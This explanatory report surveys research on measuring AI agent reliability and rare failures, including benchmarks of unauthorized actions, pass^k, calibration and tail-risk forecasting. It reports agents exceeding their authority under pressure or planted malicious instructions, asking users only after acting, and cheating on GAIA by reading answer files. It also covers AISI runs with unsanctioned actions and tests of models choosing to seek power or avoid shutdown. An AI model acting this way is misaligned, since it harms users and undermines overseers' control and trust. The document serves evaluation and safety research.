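Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to take an unauthorized action in one of them, but the 19.2% rate behind this estimate applies only to tasks like theirs. They built every task around a pressure that might lead an agent to overstep, and 118 of the 286 contain malicious material. Ordinary errands should usually be easier. However, the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions listed for each task, so they will have missed any others. Another language model, Claude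 Opus 5.5, judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authorization in 97.

### Ordinary pressure and lost context

Zhang and colleagues list pressures similar to those in the accidents. One is having so much material that the agent loses a detail it read early on, as Yue's agent apparently did. Another is a proper procedure that takes more steps than an available shortcut.

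To compare ordinary pressures with attacks, the researchers built 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. This may be because developers have trained models to resist planted instructions but paid less attention to vague requests and tempting shortcuts. But the result also depends on how strong the researchers made each kind of pressure, and more skillful attacks might reverse it.

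Another 91 pairs varied whether the unauthorized action would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. The rate was 17.9% when it would and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that is not statistically significant. Across the whole benchmark, 36.6% of the runs in which agents exceeded their authority were on tasks without direct harm, so a test that checked only for direct harm would have missed them.

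Lost instructions probably explain few of these results. Two of the harnesses could shorten the agent's history. The third, from OpenAI, did not, yet agents overstepped in 19.7% of its runs, compared with 18.1% and 19.6% in the other two. This comparison is rough because the harnesses differ in other ways too. The runs were also short, limited to 35 steps and five minutes. An agent that works on a large inbox for an hour has many more chances to lose a rule, and the study can't show how often that happens.

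### Chance or habit

Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations to see how much the outcome varied. In 175 of the 720 agent-task pairs (24.3%), the agent exceeded its authority at least once in the three runs.

If every run carried the same independent 19.2% risk of overstepping, agents would overstep in at least one of three runs for $1 - 0.808^3$, or about 47%, of the agent-task pairs. If each agent always behaved the same way on a given task, the figure would be 19.2%. The observed figure of 24.3% is much closer to the second, which suggests that agents mostly behave consistently on a given task. This comparison assumes that agents overstepped about as often on the 30 tasks as on all 286. The paper gives no separate rate for the 30 tasks, but the share of runs in which the agent completed the task within bounds was almost the same for both sets,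 at 75.7% and 74.6%.

On that assumption, an agent that overstepped on a task at least once did so in about 2.4 of its three runs on average. Most of the overstepping in this test therefore seems to come from certain agents overstepping repeatedly on certain tasks. An owner who first tested the agent on the same task, using a copy of the real data, would often have seen it overstep. Chance still matters, because a single trial would have missed about a fifth of the agent-task pairs in which the agent overstepped at least once.

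This is weak evidence that the accidents were not freak events. The study used short tasks that researchers had designed to cause trouble. An action that occurs once in 10,000 runs, as the PocketOS deletion might, would almost never appear in three runs.

### Asking the user first

Agents that consulted the simulated user before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning level and area of life.

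Agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to see, so it doesn't follow that asking prevents a third of the problem. Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both consulted the user and exceeded its authority, it asked only after overstepping. Bird's agent similarly reported the removal afterward.

The simulated user was also unusually reliable, since it always replied and always refused anything out of bounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be away or tire of confirming actions. A tired user may well choose "Always", as Robb did with Muse, and then the agent no longer needs to ask.

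### Tests of web agents

Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to agents that work directly in a browser. Their agents reached most services through tools with fixed functions, so they did not have to identify from a screenshot which button would spend money. A web agent with an equally careful model could exceed its authority more often because it misreads the page.

*AgentDAM* does cover such agents. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a 2025 benchmark of how autonomous web agents leak private data. It belongs to the larger group of tests that look for harmful consequences. A test of leaks would catch an agent that typed a customer's medical history into a public form, but not one that bought eggs for a user who only wanted the price. To catch the purchase, researchers would need a list of unauthorized actions for each website and a copy of the site where the agent could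 place an order without anyone being charged. They would also have to change the pages between runs, as real shops do, because an agent that stops at one checkout page may click through the next.

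## What repeated tests show about consistency

Testers have to run the same tasks several times to learn whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. For example, two assistants might each complete 90% of their tasks, but one always fails on the same 10%, perhaps every task that involves a recurring meeting, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any task. A test that runs each task once would give both about the same score, but only the first assistant's owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

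### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures summarize repeated runs. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If every run of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

The second assistant, with $p$ = 0.9 and $k$ = 8, has a pass@8 of $1-0.1^8$, or almost 100%, but a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 43%. The first assistant scores 90% on both measures for any $k$, because it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth.

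The right measure depends on whether the user can discard bad runs. A programmer who asks for eight versions of a function can test them all and keep one that works, so the relevant measure is pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds. If an assistant sends eight emails, the bad ones go out too, so its user needs to know pass^8, the chance that all eight runs succeed.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k to measure whether agents are reliable enough for work such as customer service. They estimate it by counting groups of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

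$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

### Customer service in τ-bench

In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service representative for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow a written policy. The original version had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

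GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. An agent with a 61% chance of completing each task would have had a pass^8 of 2%, and one that always completed 61% of the tasks and always failed the rest would have had a pass^8 of 61%. GPT-4o was therefore a mixture of the two assistants above, able to do some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

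GPT-4o is old, but recent papers still use pass^k, including *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, also divides pass^k by the average success rate to separate consistency from ability. With eight runs, this ratio would be 1 for the first assistant, 0.48 for the second and about 0.41 for GPT-4o.

Some of the variation in τ-bench comes from the simulated customer, who words the same request differently in each conversation. This is realistic, but pass^k therefore doesn't isolate the agent's own randomness. Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. A later review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and an agent that handles such a task correctly every time may be marked as failing every time.

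### Twelve measures of reliability

The study by Rabanser and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, goes beyond pass^k by using twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had passed the review and GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code.

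According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models kept their default settings. The researchers then repeated the tasks under three kinds of changed conditions:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning but imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations and small mistakes.
- The test software made 20% of tool calls run into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
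- Tools returned the same information in a different format, for example with renamed fields or another style of date.

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result on repeated attempts at a task. If $p$ is the share of successful runs on a task, the task scores $(2p-1)^2$. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at one quarter, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by one quarter and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

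The first assistant would score 1, and the second would score 0.64 over a very large number of runs. Five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is, because results sometimes agree by luck. With five runs, the second assistant would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded by coin flip would average 0.2 instead of 0.

An earlier version of the study had an error in this formula that gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. The team corrected it after readers pointed it out, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the study's results. Scores of 30% to 75% from the earlier version still circulate, but they can't be compared with the new scores because they are effectively the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

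Two other measures compare the agent's path between runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. Suppose an assistant searches the inbox, searches the calendar and then moves a meeting, but in the next run searches the calendar before the inbox. Each type of action occurs equally often in both runs, so the first score is 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

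### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

Three of the tracker's pages, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a comparison between a small model from March 2024 and two much stronger ones from December 2025 and April 2026:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
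| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Similar types of action | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Similar order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Success nearly quadrupled from the first column to the last, but outcome consistency rose only slightly. The scores appear to come from three runs per task instead of five, since 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to it. If so, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. The small rise in consistency may mean nothing, because each model differs from the next by only one task.

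Across τ-bench and GAIA, the 15 agents' average accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of development. It improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. The researchers suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web.

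Comparing accuracy with overall reliability is a little unfair to the newer models. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness was already close to its maximum in some of the oldest models, so it had less room to improve than accuracy did. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench while failing four runs out of five. Outcome consistency does not have this problem, and it also supports the main conclusion. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for outcome consistency, and the least accurate scored 0.80.

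Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them, as all three columns of the table show. The order may not matter for two searches, but it matters a great deal when an agent has to make a backup and delete the old files.

Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. A simpler explanation for at least some of the result is that the formula counts constant failure as perfect consistency, so a small model may look consistent mainly because it can't do many of the tasks. To get its scores, Claude 3 Haiku must have failed every run on at least 16 of the 26 τ-bench tasks. It was also less consistent than the two GPT models in the path it took.

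Surprisingly, when test conditions changed, most agents coped well with technical faults but were more sensitive to a reworded request. GPT-5.2 lost about 13% of its accuracy on τ-bench when hurried phrasing replaced the original, while GPT-5.5 lost none. Several models lost much more on GAIA. However, the fault test may have been too easy. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries each failed call up to three times, with a chance of success that rises from 30% to 70%, so only about 2% of all calls would end in an error that the agent had to handle.

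All these results depend on the scaffold, the program around the model. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that another could give quite different results. The test software also let agents cheat on GAIA. Some went straight to websites that listed the answers, and agents also had access to a file that contained them. The team blocked both routes for the final version.

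### Do agents know when they have failed?

After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. To measure *calibration*, they grouped the runs by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its success rate, and subtracted the average gap from 1. If an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 100 runs and succeeds in 60, the gap is 0.30 and the score is 0.70.

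*Discrimination* is the chance that an agent reports higher confidence in a randomly chosen successful run than in a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 0.57, so its confidence was almost no help in telling successes from failures. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, meaning it tended to report higher confidence when it had failed.

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The calibration scores in the table also rise, but higher accuracy alone could explain this, because an overconfident agent becomes better calibrated as it fails less often. An agent that reported 88% confidence after every run, regardless of the outcome, would score 0.33, 0.72 and 0.91 at the three models' success rates. The models actually scored 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89.

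The evidence of real progress is better for the newer Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently reported too little confidence. Always claiming success would not produce that pattern.

Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stalled or got worse on GAIA. The researchers suspect that the simulated customer's replies hint at whether the agent has succeeded, while a web page does not. For most models on τ-bench, discarding the runs with the lowest stated confidence worked no better than discarding runs at random, so stated confidence did not help a user choose which results to check. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. Confidence stated at the end of a run also comes too late to serve as a warning before the agent acts.

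### Violations in recent models

For the safety metrics, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for rule violations and graded the severity of each one. On τ-bench, violations included changing a booking without the customer's consent, charging or refunding the wrong amount, and skipping an identity check.

Recent models broke far fewer rules than Claude 3 Haiku. If the table is based on 78 runs per model, Claude 3 Haiku committed a violation in 50 runs, GPT-5.2 in four and GPT-5.5 in five. The drop from 50 is too large to be chance, but the difference between four and five is too small to show which of the newer models is safer. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

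The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's few violations averaged above that range, at 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The accuracy of these grades depends on the judge, an older model than most of the agents it assessed, and the researchers list validation by people as future work.

If every run has a 93.6% chance of being free of violations, someone who uses the agent every day has a 59% chance of getting eight runs in a row without one, by the same arithmetic as for pass^k. That chance would be higher if the violations were concentrated in a few kinds of task.

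### Does high accuracy make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that developers should focus on making agents more capable. The outcome-consistency formula partly supports this. An agent with 99% accuracy scores at least 0.96 no matter how its failures are spread, while one with 80% accuracy could score as low as 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that the argument holds for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as the two assistants above.

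Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the first version of the study, call for 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in high-stakes work without supervision. An assistant that handles 100 tasks a day would fail about once a day at 99% accuracy, and about once in three years at 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

That doubt is a forecast, and the post acknowledges that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. The three researchers expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, but the study does not test this. The more modest part of the reply is better supported. The best agent in the study succeeded in only 80% of its runs, so the way it fails still matters for now.

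### Consistently unsafe

Suppose an assistant is supposed to ask before deleting messages, but deletes old ones without asking whenever its user wants the inbox tidied. If the test checks only whether the inbox is tidy, the assistant gets a pass^8 of 100% and a perfect score for outcome consistency, even though it breaks the rule on every run.

Yao and colleagues warn of this gap in their own test, τ-bench. An agent that processes a return without the customer's confirmation violates the policy, but the run still counts as a success because the database ends in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues likewise warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user does not want. They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have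 a good average.

Engineers from other fields have reached similar conclusions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that unauthorized actions and other unacceptable conduct must count as failures, even when the final result is correct. They would also count an agent as successful when it recognizes that it lacks the information to continue and asks a person. Under these definitions, pass^k would come much closer to measuring safety.

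*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for banks and their regulators, turns this into a rule for approval. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement does not get a reliability profile, even if its average performance is high. A new model, tool or set of permissions can cancel an existing profile. The rule works well against an agent like Claude 3 Haiku, whose violations appear in most runs, but a test of 78 runs would almost always miss a violation that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

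## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

When an agent passes a test with no violations, statisticians can still calculate the highest violation rate it could plausibly have. For example, if an agent completes 78 runs without a violation, a violation rate of 50% is practically impossible. A rate of 1% is quite plausible, because an agent with that rate would complete 78 runs without a violation about 46% of the time.

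### The rule of three

If an agent commits a violation in a share $p$ of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ runs stay clean is $(1-p)^n$, by the same arithmetic as for pass^k. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

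After 300 clean runs, the 95% confidence upper bound on an agent's violation rate is about 3/300, or 1%. An agent with a 1% violation rate would pass that test about one time in 20, and in a million uses it would commit about 10,000 violations. The tested agent's true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. The 95% means that the method gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. The chance that the tested agent's rate is below 1% also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

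Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. A tester needs 3,000 runs without a failure to bound the rate at one in 1,000, and three million to bound it at one in a million. At ten minutes per run, three million runs take 57 years of computing time. A company can spread those runs over many machines if the agent works with email, but it can hardly do so if the agent is a robot in a real kitchen.

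Public safety tests are much smaller. According to the red-teaming paper, a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a common test. The largest test the paper reviews has 2,100 requests, so getting no harmful answers there gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the harm rate.

If one of 300 runs fails, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. An engineer who then repairs the agent has to restart the count of runs from zero, because the earlier runs came from a different agent.

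### When clean runs count for less

Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/30, or 10%. Zhang and colleagues found that agents mostly behave consistently on a given task, so the appropriate bound for a test like this is probably much closer to 10% than to 1%.

Published figures often leave out the details needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results in AI developers' reports. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved after one success in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used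 directly in a formula for independent runs. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to interpret, since four failures in 1,000 runs also round to 0%.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of a web agent's future purchases will be on a site where the "Continue" button places the order, and the agent buys without approval in half of those cases. Its overall violation rate is 1%, but a tester who never includes that site could run a million tests without seeing a violation.

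A new tool has the same effect if it lets the agent take an action it could not take during the test, and a new model version can also make the old count irrelevant. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers record every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects. A web agent's owner can't fully follow this advice, because shops change their pages without notice.

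### An interval around an observed rate

When a test contains failures, the tester can calculate a lower bound on the failure rate as well as an upper one. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran cyber security exercises 122 times with agents based on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (8.2%).

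The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which 10 or more affected runs would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If $X$ is the number of affected runs out of 122:

$$P(X \ge 10 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025 \qquad\qquad P(X \le 10 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

The solutions are 4.0% and 14.6%. This interval assumes that the runs are independent and all have the same rate, but the observed rates differed a great deal between models. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had nine affected runs in 43, a rate of 21% with an interval from about 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, which is still consistent with a rate of almost 7%.

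Some agents also found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so one unusual run could lead to several more. The interval therefore understates the real uncertainty.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, and had given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI writes that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behavior is under other conditions.

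### Forecasting from near misses

A test can give useful information about failures that didn't occur during it. If an assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting mail without permission after one request and a 1 in 50 chance after another, a test that runs each request once will probably show no unauthorized deletions, even though the second request is 20 times as likely to cause one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to forecast the worst requests that a model will receive in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

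1. For each test request, estimate the probability $p$ that the model will show the unwanted behavior. The direct way is to sample many outputs and count.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of requests that score higher.
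4. Extend the line to the rarer requests expected in deployment and convert their scores back into probabilities.

If the fitted line is $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, the forecast for the score that one request in $n$ exceeds is:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The maximum of a large sample often follows one of three patterns, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on this scale.

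As an example, suppose a tester measures 1,000 requests to the assistant. The fitted line gives a deletion probability of 0.01% for the worst request in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. On a straight line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same proportion, here a quarter, each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

| Worst request in | $-\ln p$ | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
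| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 requests only once, the test would most likely have shown no deletions. According to the forecast, somebody among a million users will phrase a request in a way that leads to deletion in about one run in 20.

Small risks add up over many requests, so the worst request is not the only source of risk. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

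### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether models would give information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. To save computing time, in most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities.

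They then tested for misaligned actions with 100,000 different standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The table compares the straight-line forecast with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten, and an error of 2 by a factor of 100:

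| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of requests above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one such output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: worst instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share of instructions that lead to one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

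An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, as large as the difference between two failures and 100. Forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts based on the bell curve. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low could release an unsafe model.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average error for the worst request was only 0.17. This result is encouraging for agents, because an agent can also break a rule in many different ways. But the test required at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests, which for an agent would mean at least a million complete runs.

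### When the forecast fails

The method assumes that the tail is straight and the test requests are representative. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when either assumption fails. The forecast is too low if risk rises faster than the line among the rarest requests, and too high if it rises more slowly. Chance also tends to push the forecast upward when the line is fitted to only the top ten scores, which may be why Jones and colleagues got relatively few underestimates.

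A rare kind of request that is missing from the test set can cause a much larger error. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with a simulated agent that must reach a goal on a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest have none. A test set of 96 layouts would include no layouts with traps about 87% of the time, but a deployment of 1,920 layouts would include about three. A line fitted to the scores from the safe layouts cannot predict how the agent behaves among traps.

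Something similar seems to happen with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues used requests that a model wrote from fixed instructions, so these were probably more alike than real people's requests. They acknowledge that they did not study differences between test and deployment requests, and that their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests.

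Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the line. During training, they repeatedly split the tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. On the grid, this cut the squared error by a factor of 14, slightly less than the factor of 15 from training the agent to perform better. After a further statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for their method and 26 for performance training. Their method also reduced the agent's worst losses.

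They believe this is the first use of the forecasting method outside language models, but the agent was a small neural network that read the grid directly. Neither study forecasts violations over the full run of an LLM agent, which can take dozens of actions per request.

### Making rare outputs common

Forecasts would be cheaper if testers needed fewer outputs to estimate each probability. *Importance sampling* achieves this by sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of output $x$ under the original and the altered model, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is:

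$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to write each harmful output. If 20 of its 1,000 samples are harmful, each counts as 1/200, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful outputs is one in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 samples from the original model would probably have contained no harmful output.

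In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered model by adjusting the original's internal signals to make it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

Their ordinary samples also support Joshi and colleagues' warning about deterministic tests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests when it always took the most probable token. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

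Small changes in wording also had large effects. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model rephrased the request.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and retrain the altered model to make a chosen event more common. They tested events as rare as one in a billion. For those rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples gave estimates usually within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead search for rare outputs by changing parts of earlier ones. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

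Importance sampling can still produce an estimate that is far too low. Suppose a coding agent can destroy data by deleting a file or by overwriting it. If the altered model only deletes more often, the samples may contain no overwriting. The correction also multiplies the ratios for every token, so over a long run, small differences between the models can build up until a few samples dominate the result.

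Neither team has tested its method on a working agent. Angell and colleagues tested theirs on single answers from models without long reasoning, and Yang and colleagues used two small models and events they could verify, such as the appearance of certain tokens. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a model over the internet cannot use either method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to estimate individual probabilities and suggests using the estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

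### Using a language model to play the tools

Testers can't risk a real database in 10,000 trials to find out how often an agent deletes it by mistake. In *tool emulation*, a second language model simulates the tools. When the agent requests a deletion, the emulator writes a reply that a real database might have sent, and no data is lost. The tester needs only a description of each tool, so simulating a bank or a smart lock doesn't require new software.

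The approach began with ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 with 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools. A language model also checked the runs for failures. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 68.8% of the failures it identified were valid real-world risks, and even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. If the same share of that agent's failures was realistic, its failure rate would fall to about 16%. But ToolEmu's cases were designed to be risky, so neither rate estimates how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks.

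Newer emulators come with more checks. *SynthTools* (2025) reports that 86% of its simulated tool responses were correct in a stress test that included faulty requests. If each response had an independent 86% chance of being right, a run with 20 tool calls would be free of emulator errors only 5% of the time. Many such errors would be harmless, and the system can use another language model to judge responses and retry the bad ones. This judge was correct in 97% of 698 cases.

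*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) combines emulation with records of real use by replaying past conversations with a new model before its release and counting how often the model misbehaves. This helps meet the rule of three's assumption that tests resemble real use, at least for the kinds of request that people have already made. For types of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half between earlier use and GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of difficult prompts.

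The tests used about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Even if a new model replayed that many conversations without a failure, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate above two per million.

Agents that use tools are the hardest case, because a new model may open a file or call a service that the old one never touched. The OpenAI team therefore gave the emulator extra information, including a database of real tool calls and responses. They then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the emulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

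Typical simulated runs look realistic, but rare failures may depend on unusual events. If an agent deletes the wrong volume only after an unusual server error, an emulator that generates likely responses may never produce that error. The test would then underestimate the failure rate, no matter how many runs it included.

Simulated users cause similar problems. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that they often applied security rules too strictly or behaved in an idealized way. It concludes that simulations can suggest possible failures but are not yet accurate enough to estimate quantities. For agents, emulation likewise seems better for finding a dangerous action than for measuring how often the agent would take it.

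### Rare but severe failures

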